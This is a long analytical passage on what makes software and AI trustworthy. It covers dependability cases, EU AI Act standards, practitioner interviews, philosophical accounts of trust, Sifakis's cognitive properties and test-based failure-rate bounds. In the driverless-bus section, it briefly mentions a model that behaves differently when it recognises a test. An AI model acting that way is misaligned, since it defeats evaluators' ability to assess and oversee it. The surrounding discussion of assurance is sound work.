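This criticism exposes a gap in the Trusted Software Methodology, which defines trustworthiness in terms of confidence that software meets its requirements, but whose classes measure compliance with good practice. A team could follow all 44 principles and earn a T5 without anyone writing down why a worker's hand is safe in the press. The assumption that good practice will keep the hand safe is plausible but largely untested.

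In Jackson's approach, the developer first states the critical property in terms of the world outside the computer. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software used wheel rotation as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed over the water without its wheels turning and overran the runway. The software had met its requirement, but Jackson thinks that engineers might have caught the mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of whether the aircraft was on the ground.

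He also cites Donald MacKenzie's study of fatal accidents attributed to software, which found that only 3 per cent of the causes cited were coding errors. Leveson's claim that most software accidents come from flawed requirements lacked this kind of count. High confidence in the code may therefore not cover the main causes of such accidents.

The developer states the property and then argues that the system has it, using evidence about the code, the equipment and the operators. The resulting document is a dependability case, a kind of assurance case.

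Jackson still sees a role for process evidence, because without a credible process a certifier cannot tell whether the evidence is about the software that people will use. In 2003, for example, officials certified one version of an electronic voting system, but a different version ended up in the voting booths. Jackson also accepts that burdensome processes seem to go with more dependable software, and suspects this is partly because companies with strict rules attract and reward meticulous people. He concludes that certification based entirely on the product makes no more sense than certification based entirely on process. The National Academies committee likewise wanted evaluators to see the staff's qualifications, the developer's track record and the process behind both the software and the argument for it.

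Parnas (2011), in *Keeping Things "As Simple As Possible, but Not Simpler"*, reaches a similar position by considering certification. He argues that certifiers who offer only to examine the product, and set no rules for its design, are "doomed to failure", because a bad design can make inspection impossible. He would refuse tangled code "even if correct". That refusal makes sense only if buyers need to be able to establish a program's quality, in addition to the program being correct.

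Process evidence therefore seems most useful for showing that the other evidence is genuine and concerns the right program. It is much less useful for showing that the program will not hurt anyone, because a buyer has to know something about the program itself to judge that.

### Trusted components and trustworthy ones

Computer security distinguishes between needing a component and having reason to rely on it. A *trusted* component is one whose failure can break the system's security, and a *trustworthy* component is one that deserves to be relied on in this way. In Thompson's example, the compiler is trusted because everyone who uses its output is exposed to whatever it does, but it is not trustworthy. Neumann, a computer scientist, observes that users often trust systems that do not deserve it.

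A component is "trusted" in this sense because of its place in the design, whether or not it is trustworthy. The designers of the Therac-25 made its software trusted when they left out the independent hardware circuits, but this did not make the software any more trustworthy.

Engineers can therefore close the gap either by gathering evidence that a trusted component is sound or by changing the design so that less depends on it. Jackson recommends keeping the critical parts of a system separate from the rest. If an online shop isolates its billing software, the developers need strong evidence that this part charges the right amount, but they can be less careful with the product search. If every other part of the software can interfere with billing, all of the code is trusted and needs the same scrutiny.

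Amoroso and colleagues faced the same problem with reused code. A team might build a component to class T3 but have it call library routines that others wrote to a lower standard. The researchers thought it impractical to forbid this, and suggested restricting the flow of information between the parts instead.

### Whose confidence counts

Confidence is a state of mind, so if trustworthiness is confidence, it seems to belong to the people who assess a program and not to the program. The supplier of the stamping press software may have complete inspection records, while the factory has only the software and a brochure. The program would then be trustworthy to the supplier but not to the factory. If a fire destroyed the records and the engineers who remembered them retired, the program would stop being trustworthy to anyone, even though its code hadn't changed.

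The Trusted Software Methodology is especially open to this objection because it defines trustworthiness by the confidence people have in the software, whether or not that confidence is reasonable. Taken literally, this definition would make the Therac-25 at Yakima highly trustworthy for as long as the staff were confident in it. Amoroso and colleagues accept that trustworthiness, as they define it, depends on who evaluates the software.

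They try to limit the problem by having evaluators decide on evidence alone, and for missile defence projects they wrote a guide with examples of what should count. They still leave evaluators to judge some things, such as whether staff are "qualified" or documents "suitable". They also let a member of the development team evaluate the software, which is a poor safeguard against wishful thinking.

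Jackson is stricter, holding that a third party, independent of both the developer and the customer, should be able to check the case for a system without expert knowledge of that system and with much less effort than it took to build the case. Parnas argued in a 2011 lecture that people should trust a product when it meets standards they have agreed on and can test, without relying on *Fingerspitzengefühl*, or intuition.

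With these safeguards, the confidence that matters is whatever the evidence supports, and an assessor can be wrong about that, as the staff at Yakima were. The supplier and the factory can still reach different conclusions about the press because they have different evidence, but they should mostly agree once the supplier hands over its records.

Trustworthiness is relative to a body of evidence and a set of requirements. That does not make it a matter of opinion, just as reliability is not a matter of opinion even though it depends on how people use a program.

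The reply does not remove all disagreement. Bishop and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important, because much of the uncertainty about software comes from gaps in people's knowledge. Two competent experts may read the same inspection records and have different degrees of confidence, and the calculation for the shutdown system shows how much a small difference in confidence can matter.

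By asking for "trustworthy" software in a contract, a buyer can therefore require something that a failure rate does not. The factory could insist on receiving the inspection records with the program and on having an engineer it chooses check them before the press is switched on.

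## The view that trustworthiness covers many qualities beyond dependability

A program can do exactly what its buyer asked for, with excellent evidence that it does, and still harm other people. Most policy documents and standards on AI therefore use "trustworthy" more broadly than engineers do. They list qualities that a system should have, usually adding fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight to reliability, safety and security. These lists extend further beyond dependability than the five British facets, which stayed close to it.

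### Three definitions

In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. As Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and derived seven requirements from that definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, with a different set of seven characteristics.

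| Quality | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Part of technical robustness | Yes, with validity |
| Safety | Yes, with technical robustness | Yes |
| Security | Part of technical robustness | Yes, with resilience |
| Privacy | Yes, with data governance | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes, with accountability |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Yes, with interpretability |
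| Fairness | Yes, with diversity and non-discrimination | Yes, as the management of harmful bias |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes, with transparency |
| Human oversight | Yes, with human agency | Not a separate characteristic |
| Social and environmental well-being | Yes | Not a separate characteristic |

The two bodies differ mostly in how they group the same qualities, but only the European group treats the qualities in the last two rows as separate requirements.

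The 2022 vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC TS 5723, instead defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition lists no qualities, so it has no column in the table. Stakeholders can include people who never interact with the system, and "verifiable" adds the requirement for evidence that Parnas and Jackson wanted.

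Expectations are an uncertain standard, though, because they can be low, mistaken or incompatible. If a landlord expects a tenant-screening program to reject families with children, and it verifiably does so, the program meets the landlord's expectations but not the families'. The definition does not specify whose expectations count.

### When the specification is the problem

Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and Danish authorities profiled families to find vulnerable children early. Laux and colleagues cite both as systems that ended after widespread criticism, and people could object to either one even if it never malfunctioned.

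Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims and buys a program to choose 1,000 for investigation. The specification is to pick the claims that most resemble past cases of fraud. The office has mostly investigated poor districts, so it has found most of its fraud there, and the program keeps sending investigators back. The program never crashes, keeps intruders out, and picks exactly the claims its specification describes. But an innocent claimant in one of those districts waits three months for her money without anyone being able to tell her why.

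Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what people intend, so an engineer might reply that the specification was faulty and that dependability already covers this case. But the office may have intended this result. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of safety does not obviously help either, since it concerns catastrophic consequences, and a late payment is not catastrophic in the way a radiation overdose is.

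Under the older framework, the office can add a fairness requirement, but nothing prompts it to. The argument for a longer list of qualities is that the claimant had no part in writing the specification, so someone has to deliberately ask about her interests.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a related reason for regulating AI, which is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or public benefit. If that is right, transparency matters partly because people need it to check for fairness.

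### What European law demands, and when

The EU has turned much of its list into law. The AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include programs that sort job applications, mark exams or decide on loans, and safety components in products such as surgical robots.

According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, providers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This list does not name fairness, though the rules on data partly cover it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists a separate European standard on managing bias as under development.

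As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time.

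One reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. A provider that follows a *harmonised* standard, which is one the EU cites in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had produced one, EN 18286, on the provider's quality management system. A provider can follow this standard carefully and still not know whether its hiring program is fair, for the same reason Jackson gave for distrusting evidence about process alone.

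The standard with the most relevant title, prEN 18229 "AI trustworthiness framework", is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began work on it in April 2024. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still describes the original plan for one document about the characteristics of trustworthiness in general. A 2025 DIN page describes a second part that was to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the framework had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

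Accuracy and robustness remain requirements of the Act, but no part of the "trustworthiness framework" now has either in its title. The titles now name only qualities that help people monitor a system, find out what it did and intervene. The committee may have had practical reasons for dividing the work this way, but the framework would give an engineer an odd definition of trustworthiness.

The logging part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It has requirements for deciding which events a system should record, including events that help people analyse a hazardous situation, notice a substantial modification or monitor the system after release. According to DIN, the part on human oversight was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October.

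### What practitioners mean by the word

People who build software with AI seem to use "trustworthy" more narrowly than the people who regulate it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) in March and April of that year. The practitioners worked in fields such as telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and government, and their answers were similar across these fields. They considered a system trustworthy if it performs its intended job consistently and has no unintended behaviour. One respondent, who works on educational technology, summed this up as robustness, repeatability and reliability, and added human oversight.

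Other participants mentioned privacy, security, compliance or traceability, but none of the definitions that Bosch and colleagues report mentions fairness. This is limited support for equating trustworthiness with dependability, because the researchers chose participants for their varied experience, not to represent the industry, and all 18 were senior technical or strategic staff. None took part as a benefit claimant or a rejected job applicant, and the people who write specifications may not be the first to notice whom a specification harms.

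Even this narrower standard is difficult for generative AI to meet, because it can give different answers to the same question. A defence architect said that people will not use a system if they do the same thing twice and get completely different results. A developer of airline crew-planning software described output that is right eight times in ten. A user should expect two of every ten such outputs to be wrong, but has to check all ten to find them.

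Bosch and colleagues found four ways of dealing with this. The crew-planning company measures results in use, as it did with earlier software whose workings its customers could not see either. This is reasonable when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A developer of underwater vehicles relies on staged tests instead. It told the researchers that when engineers gave a vehicle more autonomy without repeating the tests, the five-million-dollar machine went off course and triggered its emergency stop.

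The defence architect accepts a margin of error and reruns the software until the result falls within it. A government digital service treats its language model as untrustworthy and never passes it citizens' raw personal data.

These organisations could agree on a definition of trustworthiness and still reject each other's evidence. Good results in use would not satisfy an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is one failure in a hundred million hours. He said his field has no methods yet for showing that a system meets this target, and concluded, "We don't have trustworthiness at all".

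### Why the lists disagree

Researchers have not settled on a list of these qualities either. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 works, found taxonomies with anywhere from five characteristics to 40 or more, and identified four sources of disagreement.

Accounts of what makes an autonomous system trustworthy differ partly because "autonomous system" can mean anything from a simple controller to a learning agent. Researchers also worry about different aspects of autonomy, such as the lack of human supervision, the difficulty of understanding the system, or behaviour that changes after release. They write for different people, and a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know different things about it than an auditor does. The stakes also vary, so an aircraft needs checks that would be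 excessive for a less critical machine.

This was a deliberately rapid review, and the researchers call their comparison of the works interpretive. But none of the four sources of difference they identify is a direct dispute about what it means to deserve trust. If they are right, many of the lists differ because their authors had different machines and people in mind, and a single list for all software would be a mistake.

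Máté and colleagues find a common core and divide it into *ability* and *assessability*. Ability means that a system dependably does what people intend, and assessability means that people can evaluate whether it does. These correspond closely to dependability and justified confidence. For the details, they adapted NIST's characteristics, and in 2026 they were still using the framework's original version, from January 2023.

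### Accountability against privacy

The draft standard on logging shows how two of the listed qualities can conflict. It has extra clauses for remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for instance by their faces). These cover records of the input data, the reference database and the people who review the results. Another clause covers privacy.

Suppose a football stadium uses a program to compare the faces of 20,000 spectators with photographs of 100 banned supporters. Ten of the banned supporters turn up, and the program recognises eight of them. It also flags four people who are not banned. If stewards turn one of those four away, that person needs a record to prove that the program made a mistake. The stadium can provide this by keeping one image of each of the 12 people the program flagged.

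Those images would not help anyone investigate the two misses. They also would not show whether the program treats different groups equally. Suppose three of the four people it wrongly flagged are black. To interpret this, an auditor has to know how many black spectators walked past without being flagged. If 2,000 of the spectators were black, the program wrongly flagged about one in 670 of them, but only one in 18,000 of the other spectators.

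To let an auditor work this out, the stadium would have to keep everyone's image, or at least record everyone's apparent race. Over 20 home games it would collect 400,000 images, nearly all of people who had only come to watch football. Keeping more data would let an auditor check more, but it would also let a thief steal more.

A list that includes both accountability and privacy does not determine how much data to keep. The stadium might keep the flagged images until the deadline for appeals, delete the rest the same night, and measure error rates separately in a trial with volunteers. This would be a sensible compromise for most spectators, but nobody could investigate the misses, and volunteers in good light may be easier to recognise than a crowd wearing hats and scarves in the rain.

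### Adding up the qualities

The attributes of dependability can already conflict with each other. Of the two radiotherapy programs, for example, one was more reliable and the other safer. The hospital could compare deaths with interrupted treatments, and both harms fell on patients. With the longer lists of qualities under trustworthiness, improving one quality at the expense of another often benefits some people and harms others.

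The qualities also have no common scale. The measures that Máté and colleagues collect include hours between failures for reliability and users' comprehension scores for explanations, and there is no set way to convert one into the other. A buyer can score every quality out of 100, but the overall result then depends on how much weight the buyer gives each one.

| | Reliability | Fairness | Privacy | Average | Average with fairness counted twice |
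|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring program A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Hiring program B | 80 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 79 |

Program A ranks higher if the three qualities count equally, but program B does if fairness counts double. An average also lets a supplier offset unfair hiring with excellent reliability, which doesn't help the applicants who are treated unfairly.

Setting a minimum for each quality avoids this, but somebody still has to choose the minimums. The EU expert group tried to exempt some matters from such choices. It held that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This rule settles cases where a program violates someone's dignity, but it doesn't help decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

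Bosch and colleagues rate organisations on eight dimensions, including the authority given to AI, the handling of data and human oversight. They do not combine the ratings into a single score, arguing that this would hide the differences that matter. They also deny that stricter controls are always better. One bank in their study has strict controls on an AI system that only makes suggestions, and its engineering lead accepts that this slows the bank down. Bosch and colleagues propose that controls should match the authority of the AI, and offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

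### Acceptable risk and deserved trust

Choosing minimums means deciding which risks are acceptable. Laux and colleagues accuse the EU of confusing that decision with a judgement about trustworthiness. The proposal they criticised, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, would have banned AI with "unacceptable" risks and required any remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". The final Act still sorts systems by risk in much the same way.

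But whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is judging it. Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses loans to two in every hundred good applicants. The bank may accept this because it loses only a little profit, but an applicant who loses the house she wanted to buy may disagree. Even if she thinks the error rate is reasonable, she may have no grounds to trust the bank if it has never corrected a mistake that a customer pointed out.

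Laux and colleagues read the proposal as leaving risk judgments mostly to developers and giving no defined role to the people subject to an AI system's decisions. They also object to calling a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. In their view, trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, both in the technology and in the institution using it. The draft logging standard partly addresses this objection because it includes records for monitoring systems after release.

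*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more favourable. It describes levels of risk and certification as proxies for trustworthiness, which allow a division of labour in which the public relies on a CE mark and regulators oversee the process behind it. Some arrangement like this seems unavoidable, because most people cannot inspect a credit-scoring program and have to rely on someone else's judgement. People can rely on the mark without confusing acceptable risk with trustworthiness, as long as they remember that it is a proxy.

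The arrangement depends on the people who set the standards. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman announced on 27 November that she had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed. If the experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards, the public has an interest in knowing that.

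### Using a list as a prompt

Defenders of the lists can reply that a list is meant to prompt questions, and that nobody should be adding up the qualities. For each quality, people who know the situation ask what it would mean for this particular system and write down the answer as a requirement that someone can check. 21c Consultancy's *Building Trustworthy AI in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, a policy brief from an EU-funded project, recommends defining trustworthiness for each context in this way, with the participation of stakeholders. The original plan for prEN 18229 included a method for adapting general requirements to particular stakeholders and uses, but the stated scope of the current logging part does not mention one.

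Máté and colleagues apply this to a robot vacuum cleaner. For its owners, they define "validity" as covering the whole floor, recognising rooms and returning to the charging station, with coverage levels ranging from above 80 per cent to above 98 per cent. They add privacy because some models have cameras. They remove safety, security and accountability because, they say, owners hardly think about these, although certification agencies still require them.

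This example is only an illustration, but it shows how asking people what they expect can go wrong. An owner who does not want pictures of her home to leak has a reason to care about security, even if she would not use that word. Asking people is therefore a start, but someone who understands the machine also has to consider what they have overlooked.

The same paper explains why fairness and privacy are hard to group with reliability. Ability and assessability concern whether a system does what people intend, while fairness and privacy concern what people *should* intend. Once the stadium decides to delete unmatched faces the same night, privacy becomes an ordinary requirement, and engineers can test whether the program meets it.

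This reply makes the lists much easier to defend, but anyone who gives it accepts much of the view that trustworthiness is dependability. If every quality on the list becomes a requirement, a system that meets all of them, with evidence, is dependable in the full sense that Avižienis and colleagues gave the word. The list then helps validation by showing people requirements they would otherwise have missed. That is still valuable if Leveson is right that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements.

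It might not help the claimant whose payment is three months late. The benefits office could go through the list, conclude that sending investigators to the same poor districts is fair because it has found fraud there before, and file the answer.

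## The view that only an agent can be trustworthy

The claimant whose payment is three months late can resent the benefits office and demand an explanation, but resenting the program would be odd. Some philosophers think differences like this show that only an agent can be trustworthy, where an agent is a being that acts for its own reasons and can answer for what it does. In their view, people merely rely on software, however good it is and however strong the evidence that it is good.

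### Trust and reliance

The distinction comes mainly from the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), she imagines customers who learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may have to keep buying food there, and they can rely on newly hired guards to scare off poisoners. But they are then relying on other people's fear, and Baier thinks trusting people means relying on their good will.

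The difference shows when someone does not act as expected. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were depending on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Avižienis and colleagues count any accepted dependence as trust, so they would have to say that the neighbours trusted him.

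According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers agree with Baier that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Baier's answer, good will, may not be necessary, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming it. It may not be sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Karen Jones, who once defended a version of Baier's account, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Her view leaves open whether a computer could be such an agent.

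### Ryan's argument

The EU's expert group asked for AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. The philosopher Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), objects to asking this of the technology, because he thinks AI is not the kind of agent that can be trustworthy.

1. Something can be trustworthy only if people are able to trust it.
2. To trust someone to do something, you must have confidence in them, believe they are competent and be vulnerable to what they do.
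3. They must also be able to betray you, and you must expect them to act out of good will or out of a commitment for which they are responsible.
4. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it.
5. But an AI system has no feelings, so it cannot have good will, and it cannot bear responsibility. It can disappoint people but not betray them.
6. So nobody can really trust an AI system, and no AI system can be trustworthy.

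Ryan was writing about AI built for limited tasks and set general AI aside as speculative. But his premises about feelings and responsibility do not refer to how many tasks a system can do, so a defender of his view could try to extend them to current general-purpose models.

The third premise is the one to dispute. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trusting people just means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motives. AI would easily count as trustworthy on this account. Ryan answers that the account describes reliance, and borrows an example from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but it would be strange to call him trustworthy.

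The example is persuasive partly because an employer's motive is evidence of how he would act in new conditions. An employer who behaves well only out of fear will probably stop when the fear goes, so even someone who cared only about predicting his behavior, and not about betrayal, would want to know his motive.

Ryan also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy lets companies avoid blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying the car was autonomous. He therefore wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The worry is reasonable, but changing the word may not be necessary, since a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for its brakes whether the manufacturer advertises them as reliable or trustworthy.

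### Trustworthiness as keeping a contract

Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps, or do not trust a vacuum robot to clean the flat properly. Ryan calls such trust misplaced. Usage alone cannot show that he is wrong, but it suggests that "trust" has a broader sense that somebody could make precise.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI model trustworthy *to a contract* if it is capable of maintaining that contract, which can be any stated behaviour, such as not discriminating by race. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and will meet it, whatever their motive. Her account directly challenges Ryan's third premise, because it separates trust from prediction without requiring good will. But it still requires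 a commitment, and a program does not obviously make any. Jacovi and colleagues place the obligation on the developer.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the program is good, because she would still trust it if its diagnoses got worse. They suggest testing for this by measuring users' trust, deliberately making the model worse, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't fall, it didn't depend on what the model could do.

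Warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning, when users understand it and it matches their idea of sound reasoning. It can also come from the model's behaviour, but then the test has to be trustworthy too. Ideally, only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass. *Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a score, the assessor's subjective likelihood that the model will succeed on the contract, given evidence about its behaviour. It argues that being able to interpret a model's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient.

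A contract must also still hold after the model changes. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) counts a retrained system as the same one only if it does the same job and still meets the same trustworthiness criteria to a compatible level. On this account, a credit-scoring program that became much less fair in retraining could count as a different system, and a bank could not assume that the old evidence still applied.

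The contract definition is workable, and a system shown to keep a suitable contract is close to what engineers call dependable. But the definition gives Ryan little reason to change his mind. He and Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intent, so they disagree mostly about whether to use the word "trust". Jacovi and colleagues prefer it to "reliance" because users attribute intent to AI anyway, which Ryan thinks is a mistake.

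### Trusting the people behind the system

Another reply is that people who say they trust a system really trust whoever built or runs it. Ryan agrees. In his example, an eBay user relies on the website to process a payment but trusts the company to deal with fraud. If the software harms her, the company may have breached her trust by not taking adequate precautions, and she knows whom to hold responsible.

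But well-meaning people can write faulty software. A hospital might be right to trust a supplier's intentions and still need evidence that the supplier's program won't give a patient an overdose.

Companies may also have trouble meeting Ryan's own standard. Many firms test their products carefully because they fear lawsuits, much as the sexist employer behaves well because he fears sanctions. If motive matters as much as that example suggests, these firms are reliable but not trustworthy. Ryan could answer that a firm needs only a commitment to its customers, for which they can hold it responsible. Baier is more forgiving, and holds that customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him not to want them harmed.

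### What an agent knows and how it decides

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis agrees that responsibility must stay with people, since it makes no sense to jail a machine, but he applies "trustworthy" to machines. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that the trustworthiness of traditional systems depends on *behavioural* properties, which an observer can define by inputs and outputs. These are safety, security and what he calls progress, meaning the system does its job well enough to be useful. An autonomous agent, such as a car that chooses its own manoeuvres, also needs *cognitive* properties, which concern what it knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide.

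He divides these into normative compliance and rational deliberation, which has three parts.

| Cognitive property | What it requires | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Normative compliance | Decisions respect the legal, institutional and moral rules that apply | It does not run a red light to save time |
| Rational deliberation: optimal choice | The agent chooses among goals or actions by their utility, according to its values | It brakes sharply because it values avoiding a crash above a smooth ride |
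| Rational deliberation: consistency | Logically equivalent situations lead to similar solutions | Irrelevant traffic in another lane does not change how it follows the car ahead |
| Rational deliberation: competence | An agent that succeeds at a hard task also succeeds at comparable easier ones | If it can merge into heavy traffic, it can merge when there are fewer cars |

Suppose a car runs a red light. It may not have known the rule, or it may have known the rule and given priority to arriving sooner. Sifakis writes the second case as

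does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

which means that agent x does action a while its stored knowledge represents a as not permitted. ("Knows" here does not imply that the stored statement is true.) A bystander would see the same thing in both cases. An engineer needs to tell them apart, because adding the missing rule might cure the first car but would do nothing for the second.

Sifakis makes a similar point about driving tests. An examiner watches a short drive and assumes, among other things, that a human candidate understands traffic rules and is aware of what other drivers intend. If a program passes, that shows only that it can produce the right outputs under the test conditions.

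Engineers often test the hardest situations because they assume a system that handles those will handle easier ones. Sifakis cites simulator experiments on four open autopilots as evidence that this assumption does not reliably hold for driving systems, which may get through a complex junction and then fail at a simpler one.

This finding weakens the claim that testers cannot assess cognitive properties, because the experimenters exposed a lack of competence by watching what the autopilots did. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a system lacks competence or consistency, but they cannot prove that it has either. Sifakis says the same about testing for safety. The example of the car at the red light supports his view better, because no recording of that one event could reveal what knowledge the car had.

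To evaluate cognitive properties, he proposes building agents around an explicit knowledge base that assessors can inspect. It would contain the agent's goals, rules and values, and its knowledge of the world and itself. Assessors would write the required properties as logical formulas like the one above, then check them against the knowledge base and the reasoning that uses it.

Sifakis presents this as a research programme. Current AI systems generally do not expose their knowledge in such a form, and he thinks existing logics for agents do not suit a car that constantly rebuilds its picture of the road from sensor data. Assessors would also have to show that the knowledge base determines the car's decisions, because a car could store a correct rule about red lights while a learned component controlled the driving without using that rule.

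Writing the formulas is difficult too. Sifakis calls an agent dishonest if it asserts something that its knowledge base represents as false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses a case that this definition would miss. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define honesty by whether an act gives someone reason to trust the speaker to cooperate. Like Ryan, they connect trust with persons, and they conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

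Some software engineers want to inspect decisions for the more practical reason that AI agents write more code than anyone can review. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) treat trustworthiness as a property of the agent, and they include sound decision-making in it. They would have developers check selected code and also check whether the agent planned sensibly and reported its uncertainty accurately.

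### Two buses that pass the same tests

Suppose a city tests two driverless buses on 10,000 approaches to pedestrian crossings. Each crossing has a button that lights up when pressed, and everyone who wants to cross during the tests presses it. Both buses stop whenever someone is waiting and drive on whenever nobody is. Bus A stops because it detects a person at the kerb, and Bus B because it detects the lit button.

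Either kind of bus would pass every test, so an assessor who initially saw a one-in-five chance that a bus was relying on the button should see the same chance after 10,000 passed tests. In another city, 400 people a day wait at crossings on the route, and one in twenty doesn't press the button. Bus B, which relies on the button, would drive past 20 people a day.

An engineer who suspected the button could settle the matter in an afternoon, by putting a dummy at an unlit crossing and then lighting the button with nobody there. But the bus might equally have learned to look for something else, and nobody can try everything. Evidence about its reasons would narrow the search. The engineer could mask different parts of the recorded images and see which ones change the decision. With an agent of the kind Sifakis proposes, she could check whether the knowledge base contains a pedestrian when the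 bus decides to stop. Training records in which every waiting pedestrian stands beside a lit button would also be a warning. (A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would be harder to catch with any staged trial.)

A critic could still say that Bus A is just reliable over a wider range of inputs. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* quotes the engineers' definition, in which reliability always holds "under given conditions", so the buses are equally reliable in the first city but not in the second. If the buses' reasons never led them to act differently under any conditions, passengers and pedestrians would have no cause to care about those reasons.

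The critic seems right about what the difference consists of. But the buyer has to choose a bus before anyone has measured its reliability in the second city, or even listed how that city differs from the first. Knowing why each bus stops gives the buyer grounds for predicting its reliability there that the test results can't provide. Sifakis's cognitive properties are therefore most useful as part of the evidence that justifies confidence, and a buyer can ask for that evidence without deciding whether a bus is an agent.

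Ryan would add that neither bus can betray the people at the kerb. The manufacturer could betray them if it knew that every test had involved a lit button and sold Bus B to the second city without saying so.

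## How much testing and operating experience can show

The 10,000 crossings that both buses passed are good evidence of how they perform in the test city. The strength of that evidence can be estimated with a short calculation, which engineers and regulators also use to decide whether observed performance can justify trust.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw their inputs at random from that same use. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability

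(1 − p)ⁿ

A reactor operator wants to show that a shutdown program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A program that failed exactly that often would still pass 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, so 1,000 passes prove little. The operator needs a run so long that such a program would get through it only one time in a hundred:

0.999ⁿ = 0.01, so n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600

After 4,600 tests without a failure, the operator can claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below one in 1,000. Claiming that p is below any small bound b takes about 4.6/b failure-free tests at 99 per cent confidence and 3/b at 95 per cent. The buses' 10,000 passes therefore support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, of fewer than one failure in about 2,200 crossings in the first city.

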